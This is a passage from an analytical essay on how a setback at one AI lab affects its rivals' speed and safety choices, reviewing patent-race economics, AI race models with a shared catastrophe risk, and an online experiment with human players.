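Grace lists technologies that safety or ethical concerns slowed despite their value. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of humans, without any explicit agreement. Such concerns can evidently slow a whole field a great deal, even across borders. But Grace chose these cases because the technologies were slowed, so they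 don't show how often this happens. Many people also think that falling behind on AI would make their country less powerful, which few people thought about strep vaccines.

### Four questions on which the views part

The view that rivals take over, the relief argument and the shared-cost argument give different answers to four questions:

| Question | Rivals take over | Relief of pressure | Shared cost |
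|---|---|---|---|
| Are rivals' efforts complements or substitutes? | Substitutes, if the field is to speed up | Complements | Either |
| Can rivals use what the delayed lab loses? | Yes | Not enough to outweigh the relief | Only in part |
| Do outsiders treat the trouble as one firm's or everyone's? | One firm's | Either | Everyone's |
| Does the leader set the field's pace, or do commonly available inputs? | Common inputs | The leader | Either |

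Economists call two firms' efforts strategic complements if each firm works harder when the other does, and strategic substitutes if each works less hard when the other works harder. The relief view, that rivals slow down too, requires complements. The strong claim, that the field speeds up after a setback, usually requires substitutes, though rivals might also speed up because they have gained money and staff. The weak claim is compatible with either, as long as rivals slow down less than the delayed lab. The response may also depend on how far behind a rival is. A lab that is almost level with a paused leader might work harder to take first place, while one that is far behind might not change its plans at all.

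ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American labs slowed down, the sales they lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. After an accident, a nervous customer might put off buying from any lab. Whether rivals gain sales or lose them too depends partly on whether customers are nervous about one company or about AI in general. Studies of other industries have measured both effects when a firm gets into trouble.

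A rival that wants to keep up its speed may lack the inputs to do so. Followers can carry on without the leader if chips, electricity and published methods set their pace, but they slow down with the leader if they depend on its work. ChinaTalk calls this dependence "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. Chinese labs can train on the outputs of American models, copy efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, and buy the same specialised training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that they are now six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without such help.

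On those figures, a Chinese lab would probably slow down once it caught up with an American leader that had stopped, because it would have no one left to follow. The estimate doesn't apply directly to American labs, which are much closer together and so have less to learn from each other's finished models. They may have more to learn from each other's staff, and ChinaTalk lists San Francisco house parties among the places where ideas leak.

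## Patent-race models: when a rival's trouble speeds a firm up or slows it down

Economists have argued about complements and substitutes for decades, mostly using models of patent races. In a patent race, several firms spend money on the same invention, and the first to succeed wins a prize. A firm can't be sure when it will succeed, but spending more improves its chances.

The models describe those chances with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a firm succeeds if it has not succeeded yet. A firm that spends x has a hazard rate of h(x). A hazard rate of 2 a year means the firm would take six months on average to succeed. Spending more raises the hazard rate, but beyond some point each extra unit of money adds less than the one before.

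### Paying up front and paying as you go

Two early papers differ on what a firm does when a rival slows down. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays an amount x once, at the start. In Lee and Wilde's 1980 reply, which has almost the same title, each firm pays x per unit of time until somebody wins. Lee and Wilde also allow a fixed fee at the start, but it doesn't affect how fast a firm chooses to go once it has entered.

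Let V be the value of the prize on the day a firm wins it, h the firm's own hazard rate, and c the discount rate plus its rivals' total hazard rate. A setback at a rival lowers c. In both models, the firm's chance at the prize is worth V·h/(c + h) today, which accounts for the wait and the risk that a rival wins first.

Loury's firm therefore expects to make V·h/(c + h) − x. It keeps adding money until the last unit brings in exactly one unit of expected prize:

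V · h′(x) · c/(c + h)² = 1

Here h′(x) is the increase in the hazard rate from one more unit of spending. The fraction c/(c + h)² is largest when c equals h, the firm's own hazard rate. If c is above h, a fall in c makes extra effort more rewarding and the firm speeds up. If c is already below h, a further fall makes the firm slow down.

A firm with fast rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so much of any extra money is wasted. When a rival is set back, extra money is more likely to decide the race, so the firm has more reason to spend it. A firm that is faster than all its rivals combined will probably win anyway, so it has less reason to pay for more speed when one of them is set back. Firms of equal speed are always in the first situation, because each faces at least one rival as fast as itself.

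Lee and Wilde's firm expects to make (V·h − x)/(c + h). Call this amount W, the value of being in the race. The firm's best choice satisfies:

h′(x) · (V − W) = 1

The firm gains V − W by winning now instead of continuing to race, where V is the value of winning and W is the value of continuing. When a rival is set back, W rises, so the firm gains less from winning immediately and cuts its spending. The race is also likely to last longer, so any given rate of spending adds up to a larger total.

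The numbers below are illustrative and come from neither paper. In this example, h is the square root of x, the prize is worth 10, and c falls from 4 to 2 because one rival's hazard rate drops by 2 while the other rivals' rates stay the same.

| | c = 4 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for Loury's firm | h(4 + h)² = 20 | h(2 + h)² = 10 |
| Its hazard rate | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Condition for Lee and Wilde's firm | h² + 8h = 40 | h² + 4h = 20 |
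| Its hazard rate | 3.48 | 2.90 |

After the setback, the firm in Loury's model works about 25% faster, while the firm in Lee and Wilde's works about 17% slower. The levels of x are not comparable between the models, because x is a single payment in Loury's and a rate of spending in Lee and Wilde's. The firms' efforts are therefore substitutes in Loury's model and complements in Lee and Wilde's.

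The date of the breakthrough depends on the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, which falls in both models. The rival's rate fell by 2. In Loury's model the other firm raises its rate by 0.21, so the total falls by 1.79. In Lee and Wilde's model the other firm lowers its rate by 0.58, so the total falls by 2.58. The total would fall with other numbers too. With diminishing returns to spending, a single firm in Loury's model always makes up less than half of what its rivals have lost, and with the square-root curve it never makes up more than a ninth.

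Loury reaches a similar result for an industry of identical firms. Adding a firm makes each of the others spend less, but the first success still comes sooner on average, provided that one firm's extra spending doesn't provoke a larger cut by the rest. Under the same condition, losing a firm makes the remaining firms spend more but still delays the first success on average. This supports the weak claim about AI labs, that rivals partly make up for the progress lost when one is set back. Neither model supports the strong claim that the frontier advances faster after a setback.

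### Which costs frontier training resembles

An AI lab has both up-front and ongoing costs. It pays for data centres long before using them to train anything, which resembles Loury's model. Its spending on researchers' salaries and post-training experiments is more like the spending in Lee and Wilde's model.

But whether a firm can stop paying once a rival wins is a better test than when it pays. In Lee and Wilde's model the firm does stop, so faster rivals reduce the total it expects to spend on a given level of effort. If a lab will instead go on paying for its chips and staff for years, whoever releases the next big model first, a rival's speed doesn't change its bill. Loury's model then applies, even though the lab pays monthly.

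Loury's firm also cannot react once the race is under way, because it has already paid, so his result applies to spending that a lab has not yet committed to, such as its next data centre. Reinganum, another economist who built such models, calls both Loury's approach and Lee and Wilde's static, since each firm picks one level of investment. But Lee and Wilde's firm pays a running cost, which a real lab can change later. If the firm in their model could choose again after a rival's setback, it would spend less.

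A lab can quickly change how it uses the chips it already has. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a lab's computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Chips moved into capability research earn nothing from customers while they are there, so this is a running cost. If the delayed lab's customers switch to a rival, the rival's chips become more valuable for serving customers, which gives it a reason to do less research.

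Which model fits better probably depends on how long the setback lasts. A rival can't plan and build a data centre during a six-week delay like Anthropic's. It can only reassign chips and people, and Lee and Wilde's reasoning suggests it would reduce its effort a little. If it expected a leader to be out of action for two years, it might order more chips, as Loury's firm would. This is a judgement about which costs a lab can change in time, and it could be wrong for a lab that keeps spare computing power for such an opportunity.

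### Leaders, followers and the sprint between them

A firm cannot be ahead in either of these models, because its past spending has no effect on its present chances. A fire that destroyed ten years of research notes would change nothing as long as the firm kept spending. Later economists divided the race into stages to study how leaders and followers behave.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe a race over a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step cheaply or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It sees what its rival did last period but not what the rival is doing now. Suppose that the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. Their formulas then give the following behaviour:

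- If the firms are level and within six steps of the end, both go at full speed.
- If one firm has three steps left and the other has four, neither behaves predictably. The follower gives up with probability 8/9 and otherwise sprints, while the leader sprints with probability 4/7 and otherwise takes the cheap step.
- If the follower is two or more steps behind, it gives up and the leader slows to the cheap pace.

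The firms behave unpredictably in the middle case because a predictable leader would have reason to change its plan. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would give up, and the leader would then have no need to sprint. If the leader were certain to relax, the follower could draw level by sprinting.

Doubling the prize to 40 would make level firms start sprinting twelve steps from the finish instead of six. A follower two steps behind would still quit, however valuable the prize, because it cannot draw level even if it sprints and the leader takes the cheap step.

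*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found the same pattern when progress depends partly on luck. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), which leaves out luck, showed that the eventual winner often acts as if it had no rival, so in those cases a setback at the rival would not change the winner's speed.

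A leader's setback can therefore make both firms speed up by bringing them level. A follower's setback can slow the race, since the follower may quit and the leader may ease off. A setback at one of two level firms can also slow the race, because it opens a gap between them.

Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) gives a model simple enough to show whether the extra effort after a setback makes up for the lost progress. It splits Lee and Wilde's race into two equally difficult stages, research and development, and each firm always knows which stage the other has reached. The leader works harder than the follower. If the follower catches up, both speed up because both now have more at stake.

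They solved the model for many combinations of costs, prizes and discount rates. In most of them, a firm that pulled ahead worked harder than before, partly because it was closer to the prize. In all of these combinations, the firm that fell behind worked less hard or quit. It was most likely to quit when the prize was small or the fixed cost of staying in the race was large. But they also constructed an example, with no discounting and only two possible speeds, in which the follower speeds up too.

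The next table shows the solution to their equations for one set of numbers, which are not theirs. The prize is 10, the discount rate is 1, and each firm pays the square of its hazard rate per unit of time. There is no fixed cost, so the follower never quits.

| Position | Hazard rate of the firm in front | Hazard rate of the firm behind | Average wait until someone wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
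| One in the second stage, one in the first | 2.65 | 1.21 | 0.30 |
| Both in the second stage | 3.59 | 3.59 | 0.14 |

In Grossman and Shapiro's model firms never lose ground, but comparing the rows shows what would happen if they did. Suppose the leader discovers that its first-stage result was wrong and has to start again, which moves the race from the second row to the first. The follower then works 40% faster, and an observer might well describe it as seizing its chance, but the average wait doubles.

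With these numbers, if the firms are level in the second stage and one of them loses its result, the other slows down by about a quarter and the wait for the final breakthrough more than doubles. In any version of the model, losing a completed stage delays the breakthrough, whichever firm loses it.

A stoppage differs from a loss of knowledge because the leader keeps its result. Suppose the leader has to stop work until the follower catches up, and both then speed up to the rates in the bottom row. For the breakthrough to come sooner than it would have without the stoppage, the follower would have needed a hazard rate above 6.1 while the leader was idle, which is five times its usual rate. The later speed-up is therefore very unlikely to make up for the delay.

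One kind of setback does bring the breakthrough forward in this example. If the follower obtains the leader's first-stage result, perhaps by hiring the people who produced it, and the leader keeps it too, the race moves from the second row to the third. Both firms speed up, and the average wait falls by more than half. Grossman and Shapiro make a related point about licensing, which helps the follower advance but leaves both firms competing harder. The strong claim about AI labs is therefore much more plausible for a setback that spreads knowledge than for one that only stops work.

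### A ladder instead of a finish line

In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four co-authors published a model of "step-by-step" innovation that has no finish line. Two firms climb a ladder of technologies, and at every step their profits depend on whether they are ahead, level or behind. In the main version a leader can never be more than one step ahead, because whenever it climbs, the follower copies the leader's previous technology.

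A leader in this model has nothing to gain from another step, so it stops trying to innovate. Level firms try hard because competition drives down their prices, and a single step ahead would let one of them escape it. The fiercer the competition, the harder they try, which economists call the escape-competition effect. A follower has less reason to innovate, since catching up would only earn it a share of a market in which nobody earns much.

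The model suggests that labs selling similar products to customers who switch easily will work hard while they are level, but that if one falls back a step, the other will ease off. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of automatic copying, because a leader that could build a lead of several steps would have some reason to keep working hard.

### Followers that keep fighting

These models are least convincing when they predict that a firm that falls behind will reduce its effort. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points out that real followers often respond by working harder. When the small company Transmeta announced an energy-saving chip in 2000, Intel promised to match it within about a year and then overtake it. The publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up sharply in 1999 after a private company, Celera, challenged it.

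In Doraszelski's model, each firm builds up a stock of knowledge that keeps improving its chances even when it spends nothing. The firm's hazard rate is λu + γz^ψ, where u is its current effort, z is its stock of knowledge, and the other three symbols are constants that determine how much effort and knowledge help. A firm with a large stock can ease off because its past work still helps it. The follower lacks such a stock and eventually works harder than the leader. Competition also need not be fiercest when the firms are level.

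In Doraszelski's model, a firm's knowledge can decay, for example when experienced staff leave. A lab that lost a team of researchers would then have a reason to work harder, whatever its rivals did. Meta's heavy spending after the disappointment of Llama 4 fits this model better than one in which followers give up.

How a rival responds depends on how much it already knows. Doraszelski finds that when a rival's stock of knowledge grows, a firm works harder if its own stock is large enough and less hard if it is small. By the same logic, a setback that destroyed a lab's knowledge would lead a strong rival to work less hard and a weak one to work harder. In Doraszelski's simulations, though, these reactions matter less than each firm's tendency to ease off as its own knowledge grows.

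A follower can also gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) lets firms make risky moves, and a follower that is not too far behind stays in the race in the hope that one succeeds. *Two Ways to the Top* offers firms a standard method of research and a "crazy" one that succeeds less often. The standard method costs a follower more the further behind it is, but the crazy one always costs the same, so a distant follower switches to it. A lab that is a long way behind might likewise abandon the usual way of training models but stay in the race. Its setback would then usually have little effect on the frontier, but occasionally a large one.

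### Where the models fit AI badly

AI development has no single finish line. A lab that releases the best model earns more for a while, then another lab passes it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models rewards this way, with each lab earning continuous profits that depend on how capable its models are relative to its rival's. Without a finish line, a follower has less reason to quit, since it can do well later without winning now. A leader also has less room to relax, because its lead earns money only while it lasts.

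Some people at the labs think there is something like a finish line. If the first company to build a system that improves itself would keep its lead for good, race models with a single prize would describe the situation quite well, and closely matched labs should speed up as they near the end. How a lab reacts to a rival's setback may therefore depend on what its managers believe about recursive self-improvement, which outsiders can't easily check.

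Know-how leaks between labs, whereas in the basic race models each firm has to make every discovery itself. Leaks keep followers close, so fewer should become discouraged, but leaks also make a lead less valuable. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and the contest for first place disappears. Real leaks are partial, and none of the patent-race models above includes a follower that slows down because it has nobody left to copy.

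Labs can also hide much of their progress. Grossman and Shapiro assume that each firm sees immediately when the other completes a stage, but admit that a delay would be more realistic. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the delay keeps the follower in the race because it can catch up before the leader notices. As the delay approaches zero, even a tiny head start makes the other firm quit.

AI labs hold finished models that nobody outside the lab has seen, so a leader that hears about a rival's botched release cannot be confident that the rival has nothing better in reserve. Slowing down would therefore be risky. A lab may also miss a rival's real setback, in which case it cannot respond until the rival's next model fails to appear.

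Finally, most of the staged models have only two firms, which may matter more than any of the other simplifications. If OpenAI falls behind and Anthropic is the only other lab, Anthropic has a clear lead and might slow down. If Google is level with Anthropic, OpenAI's trouble gives neither of them much reason to slow down, or to speed up if they were already working as hard as they could. With three or more labs close together, a setback at one should change the others' effort less than the two-firm models suggest, whether they speed up or slow down.

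## AI race models with a shared risk of catastrophe

In a patent race, the worst outcome for a firm is losing. Some models of AI development add a shared risk that one developer's haste can cause a catastrophe that ruins every competitor, including the winner. This risk gives each developer a reason to slow down besides saving money, and a reason to care how fast its rivals go.

### Trading safety for speed

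*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The parameter e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

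If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Extra teams make disaster more likely because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If e is 1 and capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and extra teams make a weak winner less likely if capability matters enough compared with risk-taking.

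Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss setbacks, but their formula can be applied to them. With e = 1, the leader gives up just enough safety to match the best score the runner-up could reach with no safety. A leader that lost 0.1 of capability but stayed in front would cut its safety by 0.1 and win with the same score as before. If the runner-up lost 0.1 instead, the leader would add 0.1 of safety, and the winning score would fall. So if a higher score means an earlier date, a setback to the leader reduces safety without changing the date, while a setback to the runner-up delays it. At e = 0.5, the leader would win with a higher score after its own setback, which would support the strong claim that the field speeds up. But the score only ranks the teams, and the model does not include dates.

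The number of competitors also matters in a newer model of firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They also find that if more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed.

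That result implies that the field could slow down after a lab collapses, even if the surviving labs absorbed all its chips and staff. Fewer labs would then hold the same total resources, and they would put less of them into speed. We can infer little from this about ordinary setbacks, because a lab that merely loses six weeks is still in the race.

### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment. The rules are:

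- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm that pauses keeps the capability it already has.
- A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. It stands for progress in alignment research, or for how well prepared institutions are.
- There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate may rise with the distance.
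- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Development itself costs nothing.

A firm in this model can't save money by slowing down, so its only reason to slow down is to avoid a disaster, and it counts only the profits it would lose in one. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would find it easier to hold back.

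Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it is level. The firm in front may race for a while, but then it stops and waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, they advance together at speed g. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they wait for it. If they are far above it, they race even in the pacing profile, because the wait would be too long to be worthwhile.

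A profile is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose for simplicity that the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. The last column uses illustrative yearly rates of α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, which are not from the paper.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Which profile is an equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.1 a year |
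| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing | 0.1 to 0.2 a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 0.2 a year |

The cutoffs come from comparing full speed with the speed of the threshold. If both firms go faster by 1 − g, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), since each firm's progress partly cancels the other's. Pacing is better for both when the hazard rate exceeds this gain. But if a rival will race regardless, a leader that slows down gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, because it loses the gain from its own progress and still suffers from the rival's. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile for the leader only at a higher hazard rate.

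In the middle range, the same two firms facing the same danger might race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down.

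In both profiles, the firm behind goes at full speed until the firms are level. Outsiders who see a lab hurrying to catch up with a paused leader therefore can't conclude that it will race past. In the earlier case of a one-month lead and a four-month stop, the leader loses its lead in both profiles, but the frontier's delay can differ. A racing rival leaves the frontier one month late. If the threshold needs those four months to catch up, a pacing rival draws level and then waits too, so the frontier is four months late.

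A setback to the follower can have the opposite effect. A leader gives up more by waiting when its lead is larger, and Fudenberg and Koh note that a follower that slows down makes waiting less attractive to the leader. In the example above, with a discount rate of 25% a year and a hazard rate of 0.11, a leader on the threshold stops waiting once it is more than about four months of full-speed progress ahead. At a hazard rate of 0.12 the limit is about eight months, and at 0.15 it is nearly two years. If a follower's setback widens the gap past this limit, the leader goes from half speed to full speed, and the frontier speeds up. In the patent-race models, a follower's setback usually let the leader slow down.

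The firms can also sustain pacing with a harsher rule, under which both race forever if either departs from the agreed path. Taken literally, this rule applies even when a firm falls behind because of a failed training run, so an accident would start a race that neither firm wanted. The pacing profile lets that firm catch up instead.

### When labs hide what they have

Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building a model and deploying it. Only deployed models are visible to a firm's rival, produce profits and create danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival responds by racing. A longer delay makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

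Hidden progress affects whether pacing is sustainable only in the middle range of danger. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however quickly firms reveal their models, while above the upper cutoff it can be sustained with any delay. With the same illustrative numbers, pacing at a hazard rate of 0.11 is sustainable only if firms reveal their models within about eight months. The limit rises to about 17 months at 0.12 and about four years at 0.15. GPT-4's release came after a seven-month wait, so a delay near the shortest of these limits is realistic.

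Embedded evaluators could help by telling each firm about the other's unreleased models. But Armstrong and colleagues find that teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities usually increases the danger. Teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't respond later, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to choose less safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide here because its firms can watch each other and retaliate, and real labs also make new decisions all the time, provided that a lab can respond quickly to what an evaluator finds.

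### A contest for a prize

In Gan's model, more than two labs compete for a prize for commercial leadership. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and it keeps that share fixed throughout. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning the prize. With Gan's numbers, a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5. Each lab also has its own stake, which it keeps no matter who wins, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and every lab's stake.

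Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole race. Three labs bound by a common rule would accept a month's delay if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate, r. A racing lab demands much more:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, this comes to about 0.083, which is 33 times the value under a common rule.

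The Nr part reflects the hazard each lab ignores. A lab bears only a third of the extra hazard its own speed creates, so it wants three times the reduction before it will wait, which raises the requirement from 0.0025 to 0.0075. The other 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, because each lab hopes to take the prize from the others, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from a change of winner.

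In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs each devote half their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. The gap in risk has two causes, the contest between the labs and their failure to count all the hazard they create, and whichever is removed first accounts for more of it. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the labs first count all the hazard they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap.

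### How rivals respond when one lab holds back

Suppose one of several equally matched labs cuts its research slightly and the others adjust. Each of the others is now more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down. But a little extra speed may also improve its chances more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that, with N labs, the rivals slow down if the prize divided by each lab's own stake is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller.

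| Number of labs (N) | Rivals slow if the prize divided by each lab's stake is above | Same condition, as the prize's share of the labs' total gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 15 | 3/4 |

When one of two labs is set back, the other always slows down. Speed affects a lab's chances most when the odds are even, so a small change in those odds hardly alters the reward for speed, and the rival slows because it now has more to lose from a catastrophe. With five labs, each starts with a one-in-five chance and gains more from a rival's restraint, so the others slow only if the prize is very large.

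If the rivals do speed up, the frontier advances sooner, because the labs started level and nothing else was limiting its progress. The strong claim is therefore possible in this model, whereas in the basic patent-race models the field always slowed on balance. It is hard to say which case applies to the AI industry, because the threshold depends on who counts as a competitor and nobody has measured the prize or the stakes. The threshold is 3 if only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count, and 15 if Meta and SpaceX count too. Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize of three stakes, which is exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't respond to a very small restraint. With four or five labs and the same prize, the labs already spend 95% of their computing power on research, the most the model allows, so they can't speed up.

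A large restraint is a different case, in which Gan holds one lab at a low research share for the whole race and works out what the other two would do. The column of finishing times comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of each rival | Rivals finish after | Chance of catastrophe if one lab holds back | Chance under a common rule at the same share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
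|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all labs race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | – | – |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 6% | 27% |

If one lab nearly stops its research, it delays the frontier by about two months, while a common rule holding every lab to the same share would delay it by more than four years. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points by which the chance of catastrophe falls. If they had stayed at 50%, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%, because Gan assumes that each lab creates a third of the hazard. These results fit the weak claim well and suggest that relief of pressure is real but small.

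Gan's working paper presents all these figures as scenarios. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to match. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap instead of 91%. In the model, labs can't change their research shares once the race has begun, so the table describes a permanent change of policy and is a poor guide to a six-week delay.

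Gan's comparison of races with different numbers of labs depends even more on its assumptions. It keeps the industry's total hazard the same, so with two labs instead of three, each is responsible for half of it instead of a third. Each lab then spends only 11% of its computing power on research, and the race takes almost 28 months. This isn't strong evidence that losing a rival relieves pressure, because if each lab's own hazard doesn't change when another leaves, Gan's formula gives a research share close to 35%, about the same as when one of three labs nearly stops.

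More safety work across the industry could also make labs go faster. If every lab in Gan's model raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, perhaps after a frightening accident, the labs would raise the share used for research from 50% to 75%. They would finish about two months earlier, though the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. That would leave no computing power for customers. Labs in the model can do this only because they earn nothing from customers during the race, so the speed-up is probably exaggerated. Gan uses the same reasoning to argue that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

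### An experiment with human players

People may not behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a two-player race, with each player acting for a company. In every round, each player chose a Safe move of one step or an Unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a bonus worth £2.

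A winner who had made Unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the fraction of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe as often as those with 60%, about 56% of the time, although the researchers had expected them to choose Safe more often. Players who preferred risky gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often either. A third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

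The researchers then looked for other patterns and reported that players copied a rival's Unsafe move and took more risks when they were behind. The next table gives the coefficients from five of their regressions. A positive coefficient means the factor made an Unsafe move more likely.

| Regression | Rival's last move was Unsafe | Each step ahead of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Factors entered separately | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
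| Same, allowing for the player's first move | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| Factors allowed to interact | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Same, allowing for the player's first move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered form, with a separate baseline for each pair | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The evidence for copying is fairly good. In the simplest version, a rival's Unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next. The effect is much weaker in the last row, so some of the apparent copying may come from both players in some pairs taking more risks throughout.

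The result about falling behind is fragile, even though the paper's title is based on it. Its sign changes when the regression lets the factors interact, and it is significant at the usual 5% level in only one of the five regressions. The negative figures also apply only when both players have just chosen Safe. In the fourth regression, if a player has just chosen Unsafe and the rival has chosen Safe, the coefficient becomes about +0.17, so being ahead goes with slightly more risk. Players also fell behind partly because of their own earlier choices, so the experiment can't show how an unexpected setback would have affected them.

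Fernández Domingos and Han list several other limits, including that each player risked only their own earnings. An Unsafe move could not ruin both companies, so the experiment does not test how people act when they share the risk. At most, it gives some support to the idea that one lab's caution could make a rival more cautious. Players in the online game also had only a few pounds at stake, far less than an AI company would.

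### Setbacks to leaders and to followers

The models disagree about what a setback does partly because they make different assumptions about how labs choose their speed:

| Model | After a leader's setback | After a follower's setback |
|---|---|---|
| Teams choose safety once and can see each other's capabilities (e = 1) | The leader cuts safety, and the winning score stays the same | The leader adds safety, and the winning score falls |
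| Two firms, racing profile | The rival stays at full speed and passes the leader if the stop outlasts the lead | The leader stays at full speed |
| Two firms, pacing profile | The rival catches up and then waits | The leader waits if the gap is small and may race if it is large |

The first row applies to setbacks that don't change the order of the teams. The labs in Gan's model start level with each other, so they don't fit either column, and their response depends on the prize and the number of labs.

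The strong claim can't hold in the racing profile, because the firms are already going as fast as they can. If real labs could go faster, a rival might speed up and overtake a stopped leader, which this model wouldn't capture. In the pacing profile, the frontier can speed up, but only if firms were already holding back and one of them then fell far behind. Labs that agree to slow down together therefore have a reason to help a partner that gets into trouble, or at least to give it time to recover.

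A setback may also change what labs believe about the danger. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard from the start, but real labs have to estimate it, and an accident like the Hugging Face break-in could raise their estimates. In the earlier example, firms could not sustain pacing if they thought the hazard rate was 0.08 a year, but they could if an accident convinced both that it was 0.15. Racing would still be an equilibrium, so each firm would also need a reason to expect the other to hold back.

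## What passes to rivals: customers, money, staff, chips and knowledge

In most race models, one firm's setback changes its rivals' incentives but not their resources. In practice, customers, money, staff, chips and knowledge can also move from one lab to another, and the view that rivals take over depends on this. They move at very different speeds, and some make the receiving lab richer long before they improve its models.

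### Customers

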